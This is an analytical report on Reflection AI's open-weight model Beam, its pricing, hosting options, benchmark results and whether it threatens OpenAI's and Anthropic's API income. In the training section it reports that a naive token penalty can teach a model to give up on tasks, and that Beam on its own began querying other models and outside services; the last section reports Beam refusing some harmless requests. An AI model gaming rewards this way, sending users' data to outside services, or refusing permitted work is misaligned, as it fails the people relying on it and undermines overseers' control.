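# Beam as a threat to OpenAI's and Anthropic's API business

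## How closed AI companies earn money and what an open-weight model changes

Beam is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text and computer code, made by the American company Reflection AI. Reflection unveiled it on 5 October 2026 and released its weights for anyone to download on 16 October. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights of their best models private and charge other businesses for each use. Some commentators concluded that Beam would draw paying customers away from them. Whether it can do so depends a good deal on how companies buy and sell AI work.

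### Reflection and the release of Beam

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both former researchers at Google DeepMind, founded Reflection in March 2024, according to Forlini (2026) in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*. Laskin is chief executive, and Antonoglou is president and chief technology officer. The company is based in New York, and its backers include the chip maker Nvidia. Laskin put its value at $25 billion in April 2026. Its early work included AI that writes software. Reflection AI's *Building Frontier Open Intelligence*, a statement from October 2025, set out a wider aim of building open models that could compete with the most capable models of the day.

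Axios, a news outlet, reported Beam's coming release on 4 October 2026. Olson (2026), in *A powerful new model from startup Reflection*, wrote that the model would probably trail the most advanced American systems at first, but would give companies a cheaper alternative to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Reflection presented Beam on 5 October and gave a first group of users early access, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters*. Reflection released the weights on 16 October on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The release came earlier than FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had expected in August, when its median forecast was late January 2027.

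### A request through a closed API

The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights, so customers can use it only through the developer or a licensed partner. Businesses mostly use an API (application programming interface), a paid connection between their software and a model on the seller's computers.

Suppose a bank wants to check its loan agreements for a missing clause. Its software sends the text of one agreement and a written instruction over the internet to the model's seller, with a key that identifies the bank's account. In a data centre that the seller owns or rents, software splits the text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The model reads them and writes its answer one token at a time. The bank receives the answer but never holds a copy of the model. The seller charges the bank for the tokens it sends and the tokens it receives.

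Input and output usually have different prices. Inferse (2026), a directory of AI models, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A thirty-page agreement of 15,000 words comes to about 20,000 tokens, so the bank pays 4 cents for the model to read it. A 4,000-token reply costs another 4 cents, though it is only a fifth as long. Output costs more because a model can process input tokens in parallel but needs a separate pass for each token it writes.

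Written-out reasoning and the use of models as agents both increase the number of tokens billed. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and sellers generally charge for it as output, so a reply of 4,000 tokens may contain an answer of only a few hundred. Companies also increasingly use models as agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Each step is a new request that normally includes the record of the earlier steps. A customer can therefore be charged for the same opening text fifty times in a fifty-step job, though sellers often give a discount on text they have recently processed.

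Out of this income the seller first has to pay for inference, the running of the trained model: chips, electricity, buildings. That cost rises with every token. Training is different, because the developer spends the money before the first sale and spends the same amount whether the model then answers ten questions or ten billion. In simplified form:

price per token = inference cost per token + (training cost ÷ tokens sold) + other costs and profit

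In a hypothetical example, a company spends $100 million training a model and expects to sell 100 trillion tokens before the model goes out of date. To recover the training cost, it has to charge $1 per million tokens above the cost of running the model.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an idea of how much training can cost. In the first stage, the model learned from 23.8 trillion tokens of text and code on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for just under four weeks. A later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practised tasks and received rewards for good results, took four weeks on about 10,500 of the same chips. These two stages used roughly 11 million chip-hours, and the company also had to pay for the stage in between, trial runs and salaries. Training can take much of a small company's money. Arcee AI, another American start-up, spent about half of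 all the venture capital it had raised on one open model, Trinity-Large-Thinking, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*.

### What an open-weight release contains

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, subject to a licence. Journalists and companies often call such models open-source, but open-source software comes with the code a programmer needs to rebuild it. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be the training data and training code along with the weights, and few developers of large models publish all of that.

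Along with Beam's weights, Reflection released several smaller-format versions of them, recipes for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data to suit a particular use), tools for measuring how such changes affect the model, and ready-made settings for the software that serves models to users (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*). Deutscher does not list the training data, and Reflection's engineers describe the program that extracted text from their 245 billion web pages as proprietary. An outsider can therefore run and alter Beam but could not recreate it from scratch, so "open-weight" is more exact than "open-source". The missing parts matter little for the competition with OpenAI and Anthropic, because a customer who wants loan agreements checked doesn't need to repeat the training.

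Beam's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and resell the model without paying Reflection, as long as they keep the legal notices. Meta released its own open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, one day before Beam's weights came out, under narrower terms. According to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026), products built on Meta's model have to display its name, and any company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can sell access to the model as a service.

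Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active, meaning that they are used to process any one token. It uses a design called a mixture of experts. In 49 of Beam's 52 layers, the largest component exists in 256 different versions, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. Going by the dimensions in the technical report, the experts chosen for a token across these 49 layers have about 15 billion parameters in total. The other 8 billion active parameters are in parts of the model that process every token.

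The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation, and therefore time and electricity, each token takes. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. For Beam, that is about 47 billion operations per token, compared with about a trillion if every parameter were in use. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so Marshall calculates that it needs about 1.8 times as much computation per token as Beam. VentureBeat reported that Arcee's Trinity, with 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters active, runs two to three times as fast as comparable models on the same hardware.

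The total number of parameters still matters because it determines how much memory the model needs. The router may choose any expert for the next token, so in normal use all 501 billion parameters have to be in fast memory. At one byte each, they take up about 500 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, commonly has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need seven of them. A more compressed version takes up roughly half the space but gives somewhat worse answers.

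### Three ways to buy the same work

Once capable open-weight models exist, the bank has three ways to get its loan agreements checked.

| | Closed API | Hosted open model | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The developer or a licensed partner | A hosting company | The bank |
| What the bank pays for | Tokens | Tokens | Chips (bought or rented), power, staff |
| Who receives the money | OpenAI or Anthropic, sometimes by way of a cloud company | The hosting company | Chip and server makers, or a cloud company |
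| What the developer earns from each use | The price, less any partner's share | Nothing, unless the licence or a contract provides for it | Nothing, unless the licence or a contract provides for it |

Customers can also buy access to a closed model through a company other than its developer. Amazon lets its cloud customers call OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through Bedrock, a service that offers many companies' models. The bank would then pay Amazon, which shares the income with OpenAI on terms the two companies have agreed.

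A hosted open model works much the same way for the bank. A third company downloads the weights, runs them in its own or rented data centres and sells the output by the token through an API. Together AI's *StepFun Step 5 API* (2026) lists a model by the Chinese developer StepFun at $1.00 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens. At those prices the bank's 8-cent check would cost about 3 cents, provided that Step 5 used as many tokens and found the missing clause as reliably. Switching is often a small job for the bank's programmers, because many hosts accept requests in the format that OpenAI made common. The software may need little more than a new address, key and model name, followed by tests to check that the results are still reliable.

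A firm can stop paying OpenAI or Anthropic without owning or renting chips, and it may not even have to change supplier. In February 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* announced that Bedrock would sell DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and four other open models, and Amazon promised "significantly lower inference costs". A Bedrock customer who moves from GPT-6 Astra to one of these models remains Amazon's customer, but OpenAI loses the sale.

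Hosts can charge less because their prices include little or no training cost. They did not train the model, and under a licence like Apache 2.0 they owe nothing to the company that did. Any number of hosts can offer the same model, so if one charges far above its running costs, another can undercut it. According to Marshall, four hosts sold Muse Spark Open on its first day, all at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. One would expect sellers of an identical product to charge the same price, though Meta's agreements with its hosts may also have played a part. Hosts of Beam, such as Baseten, set their own prices. Reflection also runs a hosted service, which was free during a public trial in October while the company decided on a price.

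Open weights also let other companies run a model when its developer is short of chips. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and had to stop taking new subscribers three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July, after which other companies could serve the customers it could not. With a closed model, those customers have to wait for the developer or its licensed partners to add capacity.

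If the bank hosts the model itself, it no longer buys tokens from anyone. It downloads the weights and runs them on machines that it owns or rents, so the loan agreements never have to leave systems under its control. Reflection wants to sell help with this, and uses Nvidia's term "AI factory" for a system that an institution runs with its own data, an open model and dedicated computing power. The hardware costs nearly the same whether it is busy or idle. Beam uses only 23 billion active parameters, which keeps the work per token small, but all 501 billion parameters have to sit in memory even if the bank checks only ten agreements a day. A host spreads the same memory over the requests of many customers. A bank with a small or irregular amount of work will therefore usually pay less to a host than for its own machines, and self-hosting starts to make financial sense when the chips are busy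 for most of the day.

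## The October 2026 argument that Beam threatens OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 October 2026, the day before the launch, Olson wrote for Axios that Reflection's model could threaten both Chinese developers and the large American AI companies. The next day the technology news site Gizmodo put the threat to OpenAI and Anthropic in a headline. Fortune and Semafor presented Beam mainly as an American answer to Chinese open models.

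### What journalists reported and what they inferred

Olson's article combines statements from unnamed people with Olson's own conclusions. Sources told Axios that the model would be capable enough to help companies build their own cheap AI systems, and that other Western developers would release open-weight models the same month. Unnamed AI executives and analysts said that open-weight models made up only a small part of enterprise use. Olson's own conclusions are that the model is a cheaper alternative, for which the article gives no price, and that a weaker open model combined with good company data can rival the most expensive systems "in certain situations", for which it cites no one.

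Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Have a New Threat to Worry About*, put the claim more strongly, writing in Gizmodo that Reflection was trying to take the "bread and butter" of the leading AI companies by letting businesses build custom models. To show how much was at stake, Wright cited a CNBC report of a private meeting in August, where OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reportedly told investors that individuals had historically brought in about 60% of revenue and businesses 40%, but that the ratio had recently reversed. Businesses therefore bring in more of OpenAI's revenue than individuals do, but that is no evidence that they want to leave. The figure also includes subscriptions, not just API fees. A company that subscribes to ChatGPT gets a finished product with accounts for its employees, and a file of weights would replace only part of that.

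Wright's article appeared at 12:30 p.m. New York time on 5 October, and Fortune and Semafor reported the launch at 3 p.m. So Olson and Wright, who made the strongest claims about the American companies, probably wrote before Reflection had released any test results.

Forlini, in Fortune, cited results from Reflection, but they compared Beam with other open models. Reflection said Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in July, and was three to four times as efficient as open models from other Western companies. *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) gave the same ratio for a comparison with GLM-5.2 itself on difficult reasoning tests. Reflection called that figure an approximate comparison, not a measured cost. None of these comparisons included the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.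 Forlini's more general point about their business was that large companies were increasingly turning to open models for control over data security and costs, even though these models often performed worse.

In Semafor's *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, Capelouto and Gold (2026) described Beam as an option for Western companies and governments that do not want to use Chinese models or are not allowed to. Some of those customers presumably pay for closed American models now, and if so, Beam would compete for their money. Others may use an older American open model, or no model at all.

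The New York Times's DealBook newsletter also covered Beam, on 6 October. Citing the newspaper, Stenlund (2026), in *OpenAI och Anthropic har fått en ny konkurrent*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, describes Beam as a model for programming and for tasks that need little human involvement. Stenlund concludes that Reflection could increasingly compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, particularly in programming, where many of the most advanced models are closed. He also warns that stronger competition could lower the value of listed companies with a large stake in AI, such as Microsoft and Alphabet.

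Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, wrote on 5 October that Beam looked likely to be among the most token-efficient open models at its level, meaning that it would need few tokens to finish a task. *Reflection's Beam model draws an independent token-efficiency verdict* (2026), published by the financial site 24/7 Wall St., connected this to the prices of closed models, saying that token efficiency "is what closed-model pricing rests on". The argument has some merit, because a seller can justify a higher price per token if its model needs fewer of them, and an equally efficient open model would weaken that justification. But Artificial Analysis was comparing Beam with other open models, and its remark came from early testing.

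### The argument in six premises

Taken together, the articles suggest an argument with six premises.

1. Beam is good enough for much of the work that businesses now buy from OpenAI and Anthropic. Olson relied on unnamed sources for this, and Forlini on Reflection's own tests.
2. Beam does this work at a lower cost per task, which is the price per token multiplied by the tokens a task takes, adjusted for how often the task succeeds. Olson asserted this. Forlini and 24/7 Wall St. reported comparisons with other open models, which support it only indirectly.
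3. Businesses value control over their data and their AI systems. Forlini supported this premise most directly, and Olson added that hedge funds and trading firms were eager to build private systems on data they guard closely.
4. Businesses can move their work to Beam, and they will. Wright's claim depends on this. Forlini reported a movement towards open models, while Olson's executives and analysts described their part of enterprise use as small.
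5. Developers will keep releasing models like Beam. Olson's sources expected more of them in October, and Capelouto (2026), in *The West’s open-source AI race kicks into high gear*, reported on 7 October that several Western companies had released open models within a week.
6. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot keep their customers by cutting prices or by offering something better. Olson gave no argument for this.

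Either motive alone could lead a customer to switch. A bank might move to Beam to save money even if it does not mind sending its documents to OpenAI, and a hedge fund might pay more than it does now to keep its trading data on its own machines. The first four premises would be enough for OpenAI and Anthropic to lose some sales. For the loss to last, developers also have to keep releasing open models, because a model that nobody updates soon falls behind. The closed companies also have to lack a good response.

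### Why a weaker model can still take business

Olson expected Beam to lag behind the best American models at first, and Laskin did not dispute that catching up would take time. Comparing advanced models to rocket ships, he told CNBC, "To build a big rocket ship, it takes time." Beam could still threaten the companies that make those models while it lags behind, because customers pay for particular pieces of work, and many of these do not require the best model available.

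Take the bank that wants to find missing clauses in its loan agreements. At the prices used earlier, a closed model cost 8 cents per agreement and a hosted open model 3 cents. Suppose, hypothetically, that the closed model gets 98% of the agreements right and the open model 96%. The bank also has to count the cost of errors:

expected cost = price of the check + error rate × cost of an error

If an error costs $1 of an employee's time, the closed model costs 10 cents per agreement and the open model 7 cents, so the open model is the better purchase even though it is weaker. If an error costs $10, the closed model costs 28 cents and the open model 43. The two break even when an error costs $2.50, and above that the closed model is the better purchase. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore most exposed where errors cost little or are easy to catch.

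The length of a task also matters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, using data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need for it. The length of task that closed models complete half the time had been doubling about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the best open one can. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since overtaken by newer ones, reached about 12 hours by this measure, which would put an open model at about 7 hours.

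Mozilla, which has long promoted open-source software, concluded that open and closed models are both adequate for tasks under eight hours. This is too generous, because a model still fails half of the tasks at its limit on this measure, and few businesses would accept that. The conclusion is more plausible for much shorter tasks, such as reading one contract. Mozilla's estimate is also for open models in general, and Beam is not the best of them. According to Constantin, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was ahead of Beam in the figures that Reflection published at launch.

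A company may be able to narrow the gap by fine-tuning an open model on its own records, which is presumably what Olson meant by combining a lower-tier model with high-quality company data. A bank with thousands of past agreements, already checked by its lawyers, has good material for teaching a model this one task, and the bank would not care if the model were still worse than Claude at mathematics. The advantage is limited to tasks where a company has such records.

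Beam could reduce OpenAI's and Anthropic's income even without winning a customer. If a buyer could credibly threaten to leave, it could ask its current supplier for a discount, and the supplier might accept a smaller margin rather than lose the sale.

### Whether customers would move

Some companies had started using open models before Beam came out. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that his company was keeping its AI spending flat despite rising use by experimenting with two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi 2.7, according to The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack*. The example supports the premise that customers can switch. But flat spending means the sellers of closed models missed some growth, and they may not have lost any existing income. The example also makes Beam look less important, since Coinbase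 saved money without an American model.

In *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*, Werdmuller (2026) argued in July that AI models have little protection from competitors beyond brand loyalty and "superficial switching costs", because a programmer can connect to a different API and use the same prompt. But he thought the services around a model do protect its seller: contracts, connections to a company's other software and features that make the product convenient at work. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore keep many customers even if their models were no better than Beam. Reflection or another company would have to build comparable services around Beam.

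Such connections seem to have mattered in the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in February 2026 but reportedly stopped using Claude only around the start of October. *The U.S. has a new horse in the race* (Nusca, 2026), a Fortune newsletter, reported that the delay was probably due in part to Claude's deep integration into a platform made by Palantir, a data-analysis company. A lawsuit over the blacklisting, which the Pentagon won in September, may also have contributed. If a customer that had decided to leave needed about eight months, a company that only hopes to save money might put off the work for longer. But an ordinary business with one simple program that calls an API could move much faster.

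Nusca used the Pentagon case to ask whether Anthropic's products were distinctive enough for customers to miss them. He wrote that investors would not support a $2 trillion valuation if those products were becoming "low-margin commodities", goods so similar across sellers that buyers choose mainly by price. He was not writing about Beam, but the argument about Beam predicts the same outcome. His newsletter also mentioned a report that Meta and Microsoft were moving to reduce their employees' use of Claude. Both companies develop their own models, so they have a reason to do this that most of Anthropic's customers lack.

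It is less clear why businesses had made so little use of open models by October. Olson reported that banks and the Pentagon avoid highly capable Chinese models because of security risks. If those risks were the main obstacle, an American model such as Beam could lead many more businesses to use open models. Beam would have much less effect if companies were staying with closed models because they worked better or came with better support.

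Wright's article describes American open models as "few and far between", which favours the first explanation. Forlini, however, lists several that were available before Beam: Nvidia's Nemotron, Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and open models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. A company whose only objection to open models was that they were Chinese could already have used one of these, so Beam would have to be better or cheaper to change its mind.

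Even if Beam is suitable for much of the work, the loss to closed sellers could be modest. In an example with invented numbers, Beam is good enough for half of what businesses spend on closed APIs, customers would benefit from moving 60% of that half, and they actually move a fifth of that amount. The sellers would then lose 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 6%, of their API income. The loss depends as much on customers' willingness to move as on the model's quality.

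### Beam's part in a wider threat

Marshall reported that Reflection was also pitching Beam against the Chinese open models that many American businesses had already adopted to save money. Reflection was betting that, if Beam performed competitively, these businesses would care more about how many tokens it needed for each task. OpenAI and Anthropic lose no revenue when a business replaces a Chinese model such as GLM-5.2 with Beam, because the business has already moved that work elsewhere. Beam's success could therefore come largely at the expense of Chinese developers and the companies that host their models.

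FutureSearch was sceptical about Reflection's prospects. Its median forecast had Reflection earning at a rate of $35 million a year by the end of 2027, with a range of $1 million to $350 million. It gave a Reflection model a 5% chance of leading Artificial Analysis's ranking of open models at any time before 2028, even though the leader had been changing every month or two.

Beam could hurt its closed competitors even if Reflection fails commercially. Hosting companies owe Reflection nothing, so money that leaves OpenAI might never reach Reflection. Reflection could also grow without taking business from OpenAI or Anthropic, through government contracts that neither was going to get.

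If Meta's model or the next release from Z.ai does the bank's work more cheaply than Beam, OpenAI and Anthropic lose the same 8 cents per agreement as they would to Beam. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about open models in general, which doesn't depend on one start-up's first model, but any lost sales are harder to attribute to Beam. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (July 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all still depended on selling closed models. But OpenAI and Google already had open models too, so they could compete for some of the customers who wanted one.

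## How Beam performs against closed and Chinese models

Beam trails the most advanced American models, as Olson expected, and several Chinese models that anyone can download. The gap varies widely by test. Beam matches GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Reflection chose as its main comparison, on two coding tests from the launch, but on the newest independent tests, which are harder, it ranks near the bottom of the open models.

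### Coding and agent tests

Reflection built Beam for coding, reasoning and agent work. Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives a model a task to complete on the command line and automatically checks whether it succeeded. DeepSWE 1.1 tests software engineering. Artificial Analysis uses DeepSWE and a version of Terminal-Bench to measure how well coding agents complete engineering tasks from start to finish. *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (Pogorelec, 2026) compares Beam's results with those of three Chinese open models.

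| Model | Developer | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 90.6 | 74.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 88.3 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 81.0 | 44.0 |
| Beam | Reflection AI | 80.1 | 44.4 |

Reflection ran Beam's tests itself and took competitors' scores from Artificial Analysis and DataCurve, a company that supplies coding data. Scores like these can shift by a point or two depending on the time limit or the software that connects the model to the command line, so Beam and GLM-5.2 are effectively tied.

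DeepSeek's model is clearly better than both. On Terminal-Bench, Beam failed 19.9% of the jobs, about twice DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 9.4%. On DeepSWE, Beam failed more than half of the jobs and DeepSeek about a quarter. This is awkward for Reflection because the two models are meant for the same kind of customer. Antonoglou told Marshall that developers get most of their tokens from "flash" models, the fast, mid-sized models that companies such as DeepSeek release for everyday work. He counts Beam among them.

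GLM-5.2 was also no longer Z.ai's newest model when Reflection made the comparison. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, a month after GLM-5.2, according to Forlini.

For a bank that wants its loan agreements checked, a model's skill with long documents matters more than its skill with command lines. Beam accepts up to a million tokens at once, enough for fifty agreements of 20,000 tokens each. A model that accepts that much text can still overlook a clause in the middle, so developers also test whether it answers questions about long texts correctly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Beam as "approaching" Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max on one such test, LongBench-v2, which means Beam scored lower.

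### How Reflection trained Beam to use fewer tokens

During the four weeks of reinforcement learning, Reflection trained Beam to finish tasks in fewer tokens. A grader scored each attempt, and the training software adjusted the model's weights to make behavior that led to high scores more likely.

Beam made more than 100 million attempts in nearly a million practice environments, according to Pogorelec, or about a hundred attempts per environment on average. It worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments where it could run code without doing damage, and Reflection used about 1.3 billion of them for training and grading. According to the technical report, 110,000 attempts ran at the same time. These figures imply that an average attempt could have lasted up to about 45 minutes, long enough for a job with many steps. The chips that generated attempts did not have to wait for the slowest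 attempts to finish before the weights changed, and each update took 12 seconds.

Rewarding only success does not discourage long outputs, so Reflection also penalised the model for unnecessary tokens. Antonoglou told Marshall that if a team applies such a penalty "naively", the model "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up takes fewer tokens.

A simple reward with invented numbers shows how this happens. Each attempt earns 1 point if it succeeds and loses 0.02 points for every thousand tokens:

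reward = success (1 or 0) − 0.02 × thousands of tokens

Early in training, the model might solve a hard task once in ten attempts and use 40,000 tokens each time. Its average reward is 0.1 − 0.8, or −0.7. If it immediately replies that it cannot do the task, it gets about zero, so training pushes it towards giving up. Once it gives up every time, it has no successes to learn from. A model that already solves the task in six attempts out of ten, using 20,000 tokens each time, averages 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. It does better by working than by giving up, and it can raise its reward further by finding a shorter solution.

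Antonoglou said Reflection avoided the problem by training the model with a very large amount of reinforcement learning, so that it learned to solve tasks and stay brief at the same time. In the example, more training alone would not help if the penalty were that heavy from the start. A developer could introduce the penalty later or apply it only to successful attempts.

When asked what Beam had lost in exchange for shorter answers, Antonoglou replied, "You don't give up anything." To check this, Reflection would have to train the same model without the penalty and compare the scores. The finished model's scores alone don't show whether shorter answers contributed to Beam's deficit against DeepSeek.

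Beam also learned skills that Reflection wasn't trying to teach it at the time. Its browsing scores rose during a phase of training that contained no browsing tasks, Pogorelec reports. When it had web access, it began to find and query other language models and to use online services that extract text from images. This behavior may help it finish more jobs, but a bank would have to make sure that it wasn't sending loan agreements to outside services.

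According to Reflection, Beam's scores were still rising with more reinforcement learning, with "no sign of a plateau". In the earlier stage of training, the largest model performed about as well as the company had predicted from testing its methods on a series of smaller ones. A bigger model trained for longer would therefore probably be better, and FutureSearch notes that Reflection is already training one. Its competitors can also train for longer, so Reflection may still not catch up.

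### Results from Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis combines its tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index. The reported scores for Beam seem to contradict each other. In its overview of Reflection, FutureSearch puts Beam at 18, eleventh of the twelve open models listed, but also says that it debuted 16 points behind the leader, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 46, which would put Beam at 30.

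The two figures come from different versions of the index, as a more detailed forecast by FutureSearch shows. On 16 October, Beam scored 30 on version 4.3.2 and ranked tenth among open models. Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 on 27 October. Beam scored 17.7 on the new version on 13 November, and 18 when Artificial Analysis graded the models again on 24 and 25 November.

| Open model | Score on version 5, late November 2026 |
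|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 46–47 |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 32–33 |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | 18 |

The tests became harder between October and November, but Beam itself did not get worse. In August, the index still included Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which Beam scores 80. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5 replaces it with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and adds several strictly marked tests. In FrontierCode 2.0, a model changes the code of real open-source projects and gets no credit for a change that fails any essential check. AutomationBench-AA gives models office tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce, and a model scores zero on a task if it does something it was supposed to avoid.

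A score of 18 therefore doesn't mean that Beam can do only 18% of the work a business might give it. The largest test of office work, AA-Briefcase, rates models partly by comparing their work with that of other models, and the rating isn't a percentage. Subtracting 500 from the rating and dividing by 2,000 gives the score. Artificial Analysis fixed the rating of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its medium setting, at 1,000, which gives it a score of only 25 out of 100.

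Beam's score relative to other models is more informative. It was about two thirds of the leading open model's score in October, but less than 40% in late November. Some of this drop may be because the leader changed from MiMo-V2.6-Pro to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which could be a better model. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the kind of model Beam is meant to compete with, also scores nearly twice as high as Beam on the new version. That fits the results on DeepSWE, where the gap between the two was much wider than on the easier Terminal-Bench.

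The index is also a poor match for some businesses. A quarter of it is science tests, including difficult physics problems, which matter little to a bank. Artificial Analysis warns that the index may not apply directly to every use.

A customer may also get worse results than the developer did, because hosts do not all run a model the same way. One might compress the weights more heavily, for example. In August, Artificial Analysis started a separate index to measure how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as an example. A company that buys Beam from a host should therefore test that host's version.

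### Other American open models

The technical report says that Beam "advances the Western open-weight frontier". On 15 October, ten days after Reflection unveiled Beam, Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model so far. Meta's model is considerably larger than Beam, with 816 billion parameters. Marshall found that, by the two companies' own figures, neither model matches the best Chinese ones on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

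Meta promotes its model mainly for its capability and has not published how many tokens the model uses per task, which is the measure Reflection competes on. Meta's model defaults to the highest reasoning effort, so it probably uses many tokens unless a developer lowers the setting. Buyers can't tell from the companies' own figures which model gets more done with the same amount of computation.

Reflection published a chart of scores against tokens used. It includes GLM-5.2, two versions of Qwen 3.8, and three American models: Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that Meta released earlier. DeepSeek is missing, although Antonoglou told Marshall that Beam compared favourably with V4.1 Flash. Since DeepSeek's model is well ahead on both coding tests, its token use would be the most useful comparison for a buyer.

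Beam also has competition from much smaller models. In August, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out that Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point less than GLM-5.2. Its weights fit on a single H100 chip, while Beam's need seven. Artificial Analysis has since changed the index, so the August scores are not comparable with Beam's 30 or 18. But if Beam is roughly as good as GLM-5.2, as Reflection claims, a company willing to use a Chinese model could get similar quality from one about a nineteenth of Beam's size.

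### The distance to closed models

Reflection compared Beam only with open models at launch, so its gap to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can only be estimated from indirect evidence. Some of that evidence favours Beam. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna also scored 52 in August, according to Willison, so an open model as good as GLM-5.2 was about level with at least one closed model that OpenAI offered that summer.

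The best closed models are well ahead of that. Epoch AI's *Models*, a database kept by an AI research group, ranks models by an index that puts the results of many tests on one scale. The ten highest-ranked models are all closed and all made by OpenAI or Anthropic. Their scores run from 158 to 166, and the leader is an OpenAI model dated 3 September 2026.

The release dates in such a list can be used to measure an open model's lag in months, counted from the release of the first closed model that reached the same score. If the open model scores below every closed model on the list, the calculation gives only a minimum. The oldest model in Epoch's top ten, a closed model released on 5 March 2026, scored 159, and no open model in the ranking scored more than 158. Beam is weaker than Kimi K3, an open model from July, so it would be unlikely to score higher than the open models in the ranking.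 It came out on 5 October, exactly seven months after the closed model, so by this method it was at least seven months behind at launch.

A second estimate starts from GLM-5.2, which came out two to three months before Beam and performs about as well. Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, so Beam would be about seven months behind closed models. This is probably also too low, since Kimi K3 was already better than GLM-5.2 in July.

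The two estimates agree fairly well, although neither includes a direct test of Beam against a closed model. Mozilla's figure measures the length of tasks, while the comparison with GLM-5.2 rests largely on coding scores. By Mozilla's method, a seven-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as Beam can: twelve hours, compared with about five.

The gap grows unless Reflection updates the model. Beam's weights did not change between October and December, so by Epoch's dates the model is now at least nine months behind.

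### Where the gap matters

The gap matters most in long jobs that an agent has to complete without help, because small differences in accuracy compound. Suppose a job has twenty steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 67%. Few customers would notice the difference between the two models on a single step.

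Much of this long work is programming, where Stenlund expected Reflection to compete most directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. Beam's 44% on DeepSWE makes competing there harder. A company that wants an agent to rebuild part of its payment system overnight will probably keep paying for a stronger model, because having an engineer track down the agent's mistakes the next morning costs far more than the tokens.

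Programming also includes many small jobs, and in those with good automatic tests, a weaker model can try again after a failure. If the attempts were independent, Beam's 44% on DeepSWE would rise to 69% with two tries. The real improvement would be smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same job. Retrying also uses up some of the tokens that Beam is supposed to save.

Refusals could be a problem in work on sensitive subjects. In Reflection's own safety tests, Beam complied with 81.5% of harmless requests. The tests concentrate on dangerous topics, so Beam should refuse far fewer ordinary office requests. A bank's security or fraud department, which has legitimate questions about hacking and forgery, might get more refusals.

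There is little published evidence of how well Beam works in languages other than English. The Intelligence Index is mainly in English, and non-English web pages made up only 5% of the text in the first stage of Beam's training, compared with 35% each for code and English web pages. A Spanish bank would have to run its own tests before relying on Beam for Spanish contracts.

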